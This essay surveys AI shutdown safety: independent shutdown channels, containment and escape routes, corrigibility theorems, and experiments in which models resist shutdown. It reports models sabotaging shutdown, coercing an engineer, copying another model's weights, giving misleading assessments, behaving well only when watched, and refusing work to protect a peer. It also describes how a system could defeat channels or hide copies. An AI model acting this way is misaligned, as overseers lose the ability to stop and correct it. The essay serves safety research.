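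Turchin mentions Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying probabilities in this way and links it to the idea that a capable enough agent may get through every stage or bypass them all. Turchin largely accepts this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and recommends confinement only for systems up to about human level. His rough guess is that designers might contain a system equal to ten people working together, but that one equal to more than a thousand could break most of the defences.

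Turchin expects confinement to fail eventually even for weaker systems, so he would limit how often people use them. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, 1,000 uses have a 90 percent chance of passing without one. Such a limit could work for a research project that asks a system a few hundred questions, but not for a company that handles millions of requests a day.

### How capable a system the channels can hold

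Carlsmith also limits the view to systems short of superintelligence, for a more specific reason. A very capable system may find strategies that people could not have thought of, so designers can't block them in advance. It may also find strategies that human monitors can't catch because people could not recognise them even while the system was carrying them out. He notes that recognising a bad action is generally easier than foreseeing every possible one, which favours channels that people can use as soon as they see something suspicious, even if they do not yet understand it. He is sceptical of any plan that depends on restricting a superintelligence, unless developers already have trustworthy AI of more than human ability to help them.

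Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, because some limits hold however intelligent an attacker is. They imagine an AI trying to read a message between two people. As the AI grows more capable, the people move their keys offline, shield their equipment and finally use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so no amount of calculation can reveal the right one. The AI must steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over, which takes time and may expose the AI.

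A reply, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, objects that people have already broken many of the proposed safeguards, and that repeated security reviews may take years, which developers will not have if AI advances quickly. The first objection is strong against actual equipment, but the underlying mathematical and physical limits remain. For example, an attacker can steal the key to a one-time pad but can't calculate it. Similarly, an AI system can't run on a computer without electricity, though it might find a backup generator or mislead the person who was supposed to open the breaker. Physical limits are a reason to expect a lower d from a power cut than from a stop command, but they do not determine the value of d.

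Testers could try to measure d by attacking the channels. Carlsmith suggests testing the steps of an attack one at a time where a full attack would be too dangerous. This would show which channels were weak, but not how often the same system could defeat all of them, just as separate tests of two valves can't reveal a shared fault.

### Looking for what the channels share

Clymer and colleagues propose that developers list the causes that could make many AI systems misbehave at the same time, and argue against each one. One cause is a jailbreak (an input that makes a model ignore its safety training) that spreads from one system to another. Developers might argue that users cannot refine a jailbreak by trial and error, that the systems have different weaknesses, that monitors restrict messages between systems, or that operators would isolate infected systems in time.

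Operators could apply the same method to shutdown by checking, for each pair of channels, whether one stolen credential, one false sensor reading or one persuasive message could defeat both. They could then remove any such connection or explain why the system could not use it. This analysis supports a low d better than the fact that the two channels have different names and suppliers.

But a list can leave out the cause that matters. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that testers are unlikely to think of every strategy, and require only that testers be about as good as the system at finding them. This becomes harder as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's case that it is safe. A company could also set a cut-off, as nuclear regulators do, and never claim a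 d below a fixed value, such as 0.05, for any channel.

The operators may be a shared cause of failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write the code and the devices that cut the power, limit the reliability of every safety mechanism. Their point applies to each channel, but it limits the whole arrangement only if the channels share a bottleneck, as they would if all of them waited for the same engineer. Giving each channel its own operator, with separate information and the authority to act alone, would raise that limit but not remove it, because people with the same training and employer may fall for the same deception.

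Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, so that an AI can't succeed by persuading just one. For shutdown, this rule should apply to restarting the system rather than to stopping it. Suppose a system can talk each of two operators out of a shutdown 20 percent of the time, independently. The shutdown fails 36 percent of the time if both must agree to stop the system, but 4 percent of the time if either can stop it alone.

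### Copies elsewhere and failed first attempts

A power cut at one site does not stop copies at another. Suppose that in 30 percent of the shutdown demands it resists, the system has already placed a copy beyond the reach of all three channels. The probability of joint failure then rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0033, and a better breaker would hardly lower it. The breaker's value therefore depends on other measures that keep the system in one place. Turchin suggests making a model's files so large that nobody could move them quickly or secretly. A one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

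Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a system has escaped its operators' control but still depends on computers they can identify. After that, it might hide pieces of itself on many consumer devices and reassemble them once the authorities reconnect the networks. He therefore distinguishes containing a system from eliminating it, and would keep the restrictions in place until the system is eliminated.

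Gruetzemacher also recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. If several AI systems get into a harmful loop by accident, automatic circuit breakers can separate them, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash, and operators can soon reset the breakers. An adversary may adapt to each response or wait for the reset, so he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from isolating a system to shutting down networks and finally power supplies. People with increasing levels of authority would approve each step and keep it in force until they confirmed that the threat was over.

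Operators may not know at first which kind of event they face. In the previous section's model, once one software channel has failed, a second will fail 43 percent of the time, but the breaker will fail only 3 percent of the time. An emergency plan should therefore send operators to the most separate channel after the first unexplained failure, even if another software command would be quicker and cheaper.

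### The costs of extra channels

If each of three channels stops the system by mistake once every two years, operators will face three needless shutdowns in those two years. Yang notes that false alarms add up in the same way when several safeguards check an agent's actions. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns, such as cutting off power across a region, because a false alarm could interrupt medical care and supplies of food and water.

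Industrial plants often reduce false stops by requiring two of three channels to agree. This would be a poor choice against a resisting system, which would need to defeat only two channels and could ignore the strongest. With d values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, it would succeed 82 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if any one channel could stop it. Designers who want fewer false stops would do better to let the breaker stop the system on its own and require agreement only among the software channels.

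Outsiders can abuse the channels too. A competitor, an extortionist or an angry employee needs to capture only one to stop the system. Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised circuit breaker disconnect the system by default. That makes the breaker harder for a resisting system to disable, but it also lets an outsider cause an outage just by damaging it. Clymer and colleagues point out that hospitals, power grids and food suppliers may come to depend on AI, and that suddenly losing it would then do serious harm. Operators would need a way to run such services without AI, or they might hesitate to use any of the channels.

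Strict isolation also makes a system less useful. Clymer and colleagues note that an isolated system could not do most intellectual work, because that work requires contact with the outside world. Turchin estimates that his full design might occupy hundreds or thousands of people for years and cost billions of dollars. He doubts that anyone would build it during a race between developers.

People may also take more risks because they feel protected. Turchin compares a confinement system to a helmet that encourages its wearer to ride faster. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and uses chalk to improve her grip, which only lets her fall from higher up. They argue that AI safety measures may similarly postpone the first disaster until AI is more powerful and the disaster is worse. Their argument assumes that a disaster will come eventually, which supporters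 of separate channels need not accept. But a company might well treat a strong breaker as permission to run a more capable model. If the new model could defeat the breaker half the time, joint failure would be ten times as likely as before.

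## The view that willingness to be shut down must come first

A strong breaker limits what a resisting system can do, but it does not make the system willing to shut down. Many researchers would rather lower q, the probability that a system resists when someone needs to stop it. With three channels that each have a d of 0.9, cutting q from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces joint failure from one demand in 137 to about one in 1,370. Willingness also helps in places the shutdown channels cannot reach, because a system that accepts shutdown has no reason to hide a copy of itself in another building. On this view, breakers and revoked credentials are a fallback in case training has failed.

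Researchers call this willingness corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. Nate Soares and colleagues set out its requirements in 2015. According to Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair a broken shutdown button, and preserves the programmers' control as it changes. A system that repaired broken buttons would also make accidental failures rarer.

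Developers could train a system to do what people want, or at least to be averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, expects these to be the main lines of defence but gives four reasons why this training might fail. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour. Even if they reward the right behaviour, the system may learn the wrong lesson, and nobody can yet check which lesson it has learned. The system may also start working against its developers partway through training. Some researchers therefore look for simpler conditions under which a system would have no reason to resist shutdown.

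### A reason to wait for permission

One such condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), is that the system should be unsure what people want. In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know u, the action's value to a person. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person's oversight; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person.

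Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 5, because a person who knows the true value will allow the action if it is worth +10 and switch the robot off otherwise. In general,

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

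This calculation assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate what happens if the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, the robot waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without permission if μ is above that range and switches itself off if μ is below it. If the robot learns more about the person and σ halves, the range shrinks to −0.125 to 0.125. A system that knew its users well might therefore stop asking them. This would do little harm if its confidence were justified, but it would also act without asking if it were confident and wrong.

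The exact threshold depends on convenient assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and considers the patterns assumed in the original game typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. It finds that a robot that observes everything the person observes has no incentive to defer, and that simple remedies, such as giving the person more information, can make the robot even less inclined to defer.

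All these versions of the game assume that the robot is trying to serve the person. If a training flaw gave it a different goal, waiting would only give the person a chance to interfere. The game shows how a well-trained system could remain easy to stop, but it offers little protection if the training fails.

### Why an agent might interfere with the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents, whatever their goals. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its choice affects only the probabilities of shutdown and continued operation. An agent that prefers to continue will therefore try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be shut down will try to get it pressed. Among other conditions, the proof requires the agent to plan at least one step ahead, have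 consistent preferences, and have no objection to interfering with the button in itself.

An agent with no preference between the two outcomes would have no such motive, but Thornley's second theorem shows that this is rare. For example, an agent might be able to discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one. If it ranks three facts in a short run exactly equal to two in a long run, and prefers three facts to two when both runs are long, it must also prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short one. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. This result depends on completeness, the condition that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal.

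Interfering with the button takes time and energy, which might deter the agent. The third theorem shows that a patient agent will often interfere anyway. If an agent would give up 50 facts now to find 101 in the next step, it would also give up 50 now to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown, and an agent without patience is of little use.

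Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, because it may learn to avoid only the methods of interference they tested. It could still mislead people about the need for a shutdown, build a decoy button or create new versions of itself that ignore the real button. Its aversion might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when it has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

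Thorstad objects that the theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to keep something disgusting in its mouth but drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares somewhat about people's wishes may then prefer to stop. Predicting a catastrophe would require assuming that the agent cares so little about people that it ignores even an emphatic warning.

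Thorstad is right that an agent can care about people while being far from perfectly obedient. But this reply relies on the same incentive as the off-switch game, so it fails if training has not given the agent that concern. It is also less reassuring about an agent that disables the shutdown button long before anyone has a reason to press it.

Thorstad also criticises a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, most of those goals favour continuing. Thorstad answers that AI models apply what they have learned to new situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This answer is a good reason to reject the equal probabilities, but developers cannot infer from it how reliably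 a willingness to shut down will carry over.

### Agents that are neutral about running time

Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness. Developers would train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until it is shut down. A POST agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, meaning it chooses between them at random. Thornley compares this to a customer who always takes mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, but picks at random between pistachio and either kind of mint, a pattern that no single scale of value could produce.

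Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST agent acts as if it could not affect how long it will run. When two options allow the same possible lengths, it adds up each option's value across those lengths and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, it will make 4 in a short run or 10 in a long one, with equal probability. If it puts effort into blocking the button, it will make one fewer in each case, 3 or 9, but the long run becomes 99 percent likely. An ordinary agent blocks the button because doing so raises the average number of paperclips it can expect from 7 to 8.94. A POST agent leaves the button alone because 4 + 10 is more than 3 + 9.

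The proposal is attractive because it could work even if the agent has a terrible goal. But it works only if blocking the button sets back the agent's goal in some way. Otherwise the two sums would be equal, and the agent would have no reason to leave the button alone.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train such agents. Their agents collected coins on small grids with a button for delaying shutdown. Each agent faced the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier choices, and earned less for run lengths it had already chosen often. The best strategy was therefore to pick a length at random and collect as many coins as possible in that time.

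On unfamiliar grids, two kinds of agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means a perfectly even choice between the lengths. They scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, which is the share of available coins they collected given the length they chose. A language model answering multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored higher, with 0.96 for neutrality and 1 for usefulness.

These results show that training can produce the pattern in simple settings. They do not show that the agents will refrain from delaying shutdown, since a perfectly neutral agent presses the delay button half the time. The prediction that such an agent would not give anything up to avoid shutdown comes from Thornley's proof.

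Thorstad thinks the proposal sacrifices too much performance. Even if the delay button gives access to a thousand extra coins, a neutral agent ignores it half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins collected, though Thornley argues that POST agents could still be useful in the wider world. A company that had to give up much performance for neutrality might decide not to use the proposal.

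### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes another approach and builds obedience into the system's goals. The system has five values: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. Its total score is

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

where U₁ to U₅ are its scores on the five values, in that order. The weights, α₁ to α₅, fall steeply enough that success at the task can never make up for disobedience.

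For example, let the weights be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. The system scores +1 for deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval, so it loses 20 points by not waiting. Acting without approval could gain it at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding side effects and 2 for the task. It can't gain any points for the off switch, because waiting already leaves the switch usable. The possible gains total 19 points, which is less than the 20 it would lose, so the system waits.

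Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, the best strategy in a single round is always to wait, whatever information the person and the system each have and even if the person makes mistakes. This avoids the main weakness of the off-switch game, in which a confident system acts without waiting. If the system has learned the five values slightly incorrectly or plans imperfectly, the bound on the chance of a violation rises in proportion to the error.

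The theorem for many rounds is much weaker because its conditions can hold only for a system that gives very little weight to future rewards. Let γ be the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now, and let M be the sum of the first four weights plus the most that the task can add to or take from the score in a round. The theorem requires every safety margin, such as the one-point gap between 20 and 19, to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). The margin for side effects is at most α₄, which is less than M/4 because M also includes three larger weights, so γ must be below 1/9.

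Such a system would give up one unit of reward now only to gain more than nine in the next round. The theorem's upper limit on the chance of a violation also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so even a tiny error in the learned values would soon make the guarantee meaningless.

Both guarantees also assume that training has given the system roughly the right values. Nayebi suggests ways to measure these values, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness, but acknowledges that the measures for truthfulness and side effects work only for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. Agents that work for hours would need better measures. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary system, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever violate corrigibility, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

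Developers could combine these approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for uncertainty about what people want, preference gaps like a POST agent's, and values ranked so strictly that no amount of a lower one outweighs a higher one.

### Willing agents that become unwilling together

The guarantees so far concern one system at a time. Agrawal and colleagues show that two agents can each be willing to wait for permission when alone but unwilling when they work together.

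In their example, two AI agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager's decision or cancel the campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 percent of the budget and the second 60 percent. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes (β = 1). The table shows the value each agent expects from each combination of choices, with agent 1's value first.

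| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 cancels, agent 1 prefers to wait, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. The same holds for agent 2 if agent 1 cancels. But if agent 2 waits or launches, agent 1 does better by launching, and agent 2 then does better by launching too. Both launching is the only combination of definite choices in which neither agent would gain by changing its own, though both would expect to do better if both waited.

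They launch because each distrusts the other's campaign. If an agent waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. By launching its own, the agent at least takes some of the budget away from the other.

A developer who tested each agent alone would find both willing to wait. The shared budget matters because, as Agrawal and colleagues prove, agents that are willing to wait alone remain willing together if the value of both actions is the sum of their separate values. They found that the problem occurs with many other ways of combining the values. In their model, however, the agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, and communication might help them agree to wait. The example is also close to the limit, since an agent working alone would stop waiting if it valued its own campaign at more than 0.5.

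### Weaknesses that training techniques share

Developers might hope to offset the flaws of one training technique by adding others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven techniques, which suggests how well this could work. The table shows how many of the techniques each failure mode affects.

| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
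| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| The model learns early to feign good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes the model misbehave widely | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

The exact counts are uncertain. For instance, the paper's discussion suggests that one more technique is vulnerable to deception and collusion than its table shows. It is clearer that the techniques developers can most easily add to current models tend to fail together. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model share five of the seven failure modes. Adding the other two to training on human feedback may therefore bring little extra safety.

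More unusual techniques share fewer risks. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly and does not require anyone to judge its answers. These two share only the risk of dangerous generalisation. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals, avoids even that risk, but would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

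The paper is a theoretical assessment and does not estimate how often any technique fails. It also leaves out monitoring and shutdown channels, so it gives no evidence that a power cut would fail along with the training.

### Does willingness fail separately from the channels?

Copies of one model share its training, so a flaw in that training can affect all of them. Suppose training has a 1 percent chance of leaving a model unwilling to be shut down. A company that runs 100 copies then has a 1 percent chance of facing 100 resisting systems at once. If it ran 100 different models whose flaws were independent, it would expect one resisting system on average, which its operators could deal with by hand. Copies with different tasks or instructions may behave differently, so a shared flaw might not appear in all of them. But a company should not count a copy that monitors another copy as a separate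 protection.

A flaw that makes a system resist shutdown can also make it seem willing. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would resist, and that a willing model always passes their shutdown test. If a resisting model would pass one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability of resistance to about 1 percent. If a resisting model can usually recognise the test and would pass nine times in ten, the probability falls only to about 9 percent. Repeating the test adds little if the model recognises it every time.

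A power cut fails for different reasons than a model's willingness to be shut down. Bad training data might make the model resist, but it cannot jam a circuit breaker, and a jammed breaker has no effect on whether the model resists. If the probability of resistance, q, is 0.1 percent and the probability that a resisting system defeats the breaker, d, is 5 percent, resistance leads to a failed shutdown on at most one demand in 20,000. Multiplying q by d is correct because d is already conditional on resistance.

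But a stop command that the system has to carry out itself depends on the system's willingness, so it is no fallback if that willingness fails.

Even a breaker is not fully independent of willingness, because both may fail more often as models become more capable. Suppose that half of all demands involve weaker models, for which q is 0.1 percent and the breaker's d is 5 percent. The other half involve stronger models, which are better at hiding their flaws and misleading guards, so q is 2 percent and d is 50 percent. Multiplying the averages gives a failure rate of 0.29 percent, but the actual rate is 0.50 percent. An operator who measured both protections only on weaker models would expect a rate of 0.005 percent, which is even further off.

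Halving the breaker's d reduces the risk from resistance as much as halving q, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to put willingness first. The best argument for starting with willingness is that people may be unable to keep d low as AI systems improve. However, no one can yet reliably inspect a model's willingness, while operators can inspect a breaker. A company that trusted its training might also neglect the breaker, because a system that obeys every stop command gives staff little reason to use the breaker. Salem's breakers went without preventive maintenance for more than six years.

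## Do AI systems interfere with shutdown?

All the views described so far depend on assumptions about how AI systems behave when someone tries to stop them. Since 2025, researchers have tested those assumptions by telling an AI model that it or another model will be shut down, and recording what it does. Many models have interfered with the shutdown, some in nearly every run. But changing a sentence or two in the instructions often prevented this, and researchers disagree about how far the results apply outside a test.

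### Palisade's experiments

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. A model works through simple maths problems on a simulated computer and has to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warns it that the next command will shut the computer down. The model can run the command and leave its work unfinished, or it can interfere with the shutdown and carry on. Palisade counts only successful interference, so a model that looks for a way around the shutdown but gives up counts as compliant.

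In the first tests, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. Other models of the time, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok 3, never did. Palisade then tested 13 models in what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study of its kind. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

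These models had a task to finish and no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The table shows how Grok 4 responded to different instructions, with figures from Thorstad and News Ghana.

| Instruction about shutdown | Runs in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
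| Allow it | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interrupts the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow it, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

The last row is the most surprising, because Grok 4 resisted slightly more often with the request in the system prompt than when nobody had mentioned shutdown. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. OpenAI, for one, trains its models to put these instructions above the user's. Moving the request there should have made Grok 4 more compliant. Palisade also found that OpenAI's models resisted more when the request was in the system prompt than in the user's message, and could not explain why. These results matter in practice because a company would naturally put a rule about accepting shutdown in the system prompt.

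In the earlier model, Palisade's rate corresponds to q times d, the probability that a system resists shutdown and succeeds. The AI could reach the shutdown mechanism, so d was probably high, and the rate mostly reflects how often the AI tried. The rate is a poor guide to how well the same AI would do against a circuit breaker in a locked room.

A participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated part of Palisade's study in December 2025. Using Palisade's code, the participant tested OpenAI's o4-mini with the request to allow shutdown in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of 1,000 runs in the original study. With only 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 22 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between the two studies about one time in 20, so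 the difference may be real, but both studies found substantial resistance. But because the repeat used the same code, it would also have reproduced any flaw in the original design.

### Resistance or confusion?

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that some analysts blamed poor training incentives and ambiguous instructions for the refusals. A model that has to solve every problem and also accept a shutdown halfway through cannot do both, and it may simply choose wrongly to finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the most detailed evidence for this explanation.

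The team built a similar test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each of several sets of instructions. It used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
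| Allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The first row overstates the resistance, because the other 93 percent include runs in which the model only tried to save its answers or hand them in early. In every non-compliant run in the second row, the model's written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. Some failures were misunderstandings, in which the model did nothing because it thought that this was how to accept a shutdown. The third set of instructions therefore also explained that the model should keep asking for problems.

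With the clearer instructions, the team also saw no attempt by o3 or o4-mini to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. In the BlueDot project, similar instructions reduced o4-mini's resistance from about 15 percent to zero in 100 runs. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguity explains the behaviour better than a drive to survive, especially because Gemini complied even when it expected to be wiped and replaced. Palisade had found that models resisted more after reading that they would never run again, but its instructions left the order of priorities less clear.

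In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, one critic disputed that confusion explained the model's behavior. The critic argued that a model that works around a shutdown to finish its task is behaving as Russell predicted the coffee-fetching machine would, even if an explicit instruction can override the tendency. Developers cannot write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut, the critic said, and the tendency would likely strengthen as they train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that avoiding an interruption to a particular task is much narrower than a general habit of self-preservation. The researcher said the experiment could not rule out the general habit but gave no evidence for it.

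The narrow version is serious enough for operators of a shutdown system, because one ambiguous instruction could affect several channels at once. Suppose an agent has to finish a report by noon, and nobody has told it whether the deadline outranks an order to stop. Stopping inference, revoking its credentials and cutting its connection would each prevent it from finishing, so it has the same reason to work around all three. If it did, the unclear instruction would be a shared cause of the failures, and a checklist of shared hardware would not reveal it. Google DeepMind's result is encouraging because it suggests that fixing the instruction would help with all three channels.

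How much it would help is uncertain. If a model complies in 1,000 runs out of 1,000, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a company that stopped 10,000 such agents a year would see about 30 of them resist. Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work in every environment, and thinks it plausible that resistance would reappear in a modified test or over many more runs.

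Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no significant harm, that one study of one task cannot support broad conclusions, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The first two objections are sound. The third is less reassuring, because GPT-5 and o3 behaved well only when their instructions mentioned shutdown. Without that instruction, they resisted about as often as Grok 4.

Prompt wording also seems to explain much of another well-known result. In a fictional scenario devised by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 tried to coerce the engineer responsible for replacing it in about 84 percent of tests, according to News Ghana. Here the model interfered with the decision to stop, whereas Palisade's test concerned the act of stopping. Kahn reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 traced such behaviour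 largely to prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. Without that language, sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing, and companies' own prompts rarely contain such language.

### Models that protect other models

A model might also interfere with another model's shutdown. In early 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, tested seven models from six developers for this behavior, which they call peer preservation. According to Kahn, each model worked for a fictional company, either assessing another model's performance or managing the files that held that model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down.

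Nobody asked the models to prevent another model's shutdown, and the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal, but all seven interfered at significant rates. The researchers recorded misleading assessments, interference with the shutdown, unauthorised copying of the other model's weights, and good behaviour only when a model seemed to be under observation. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7 percent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro showed all four behaviours and copied the other model's weights in up to 97 percent of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied the weights in a further test with software that companies use to build agents.

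Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do work that would lead to the other model's shutdown, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. This failure is much safer for an operator than a false report that all is well, which leaves the problem hidden, like a fault in the gas detector that nobody has tested. With a refusal, as with a fault that a self-test detects, staff learn immediately that one channel is not working and can turn to another.

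All the models protected partners they had a history of conflict with, though less than they protected trusted ones. Most of the models also became more likely to protect themselves when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown 31 percent of the time with another model present, compared with 1 percent alone. Testing each model by itself would have missed nearly all of this behavior. Agrawal and colleagues predict a similar problem in theory, in which agents accept oversight alone but not together, although their agents compete for a budget instead of protecting each other.

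Anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports that some critics suspect the experiment's design produced the behaviour and that the models may have recognised a simulation. It also quotes Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, who replied, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". Song told Kahn that her team does not know why the models behaved this way. The possibilities include playing a role, repeating patterns from training data, overgeneralising lessons about avoiding harm, and a real preference for keeping other models running.

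Other researchers have since repeated the experiments on five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, including stronger protection for trusted partners. But their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points, so the 99.7 percent figure should not be treated as a fixed property of the model. They also replaced the other model with a human employee who might be fired after a bad assessment. The four models in that test protected people about as much as they protected AI systems. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, but the assessments would be unreliable either way.

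### Interference in groups of agents

In September 2026, etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) described a larger experiment at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford. Across 17 models, groups of agents interfered with the shutdown of another agent in 38.3 percent of runs, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. The article does not describe the control runs, so it is unclear which feature of the groups caused the difference. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) is an interview with Hagendorff, a member of the team, about the results.

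The researchers asked the agents only to explore their surroundings, so that shutdown would not interrupt a task. They did this to rule out Google DeepMind's explanation for Palisade's results. A goal that competes with shutdown therefore cannot be the whole cause of interference. But an agent with nothing else to do may pay unusual attention to a shutdown mechanism it comes across, which would fit the team's finding that an unrelated task stopped nearly all the interference.

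The rate of interference rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. Most agents in a company have plenty of unrelated work and might never interfere, but an agent that operates a shutdown channel has the kind of task that raised the rate.

Interference was more common when the shutdown seemed final and less common when the other agent was unfamiliar. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it. Describing shutdown as routine reduced interference considerably in all the models. Operators could apply this last result by regularly stopping and restarting their agents, which would also give them a record of how well each shutdown channel works.

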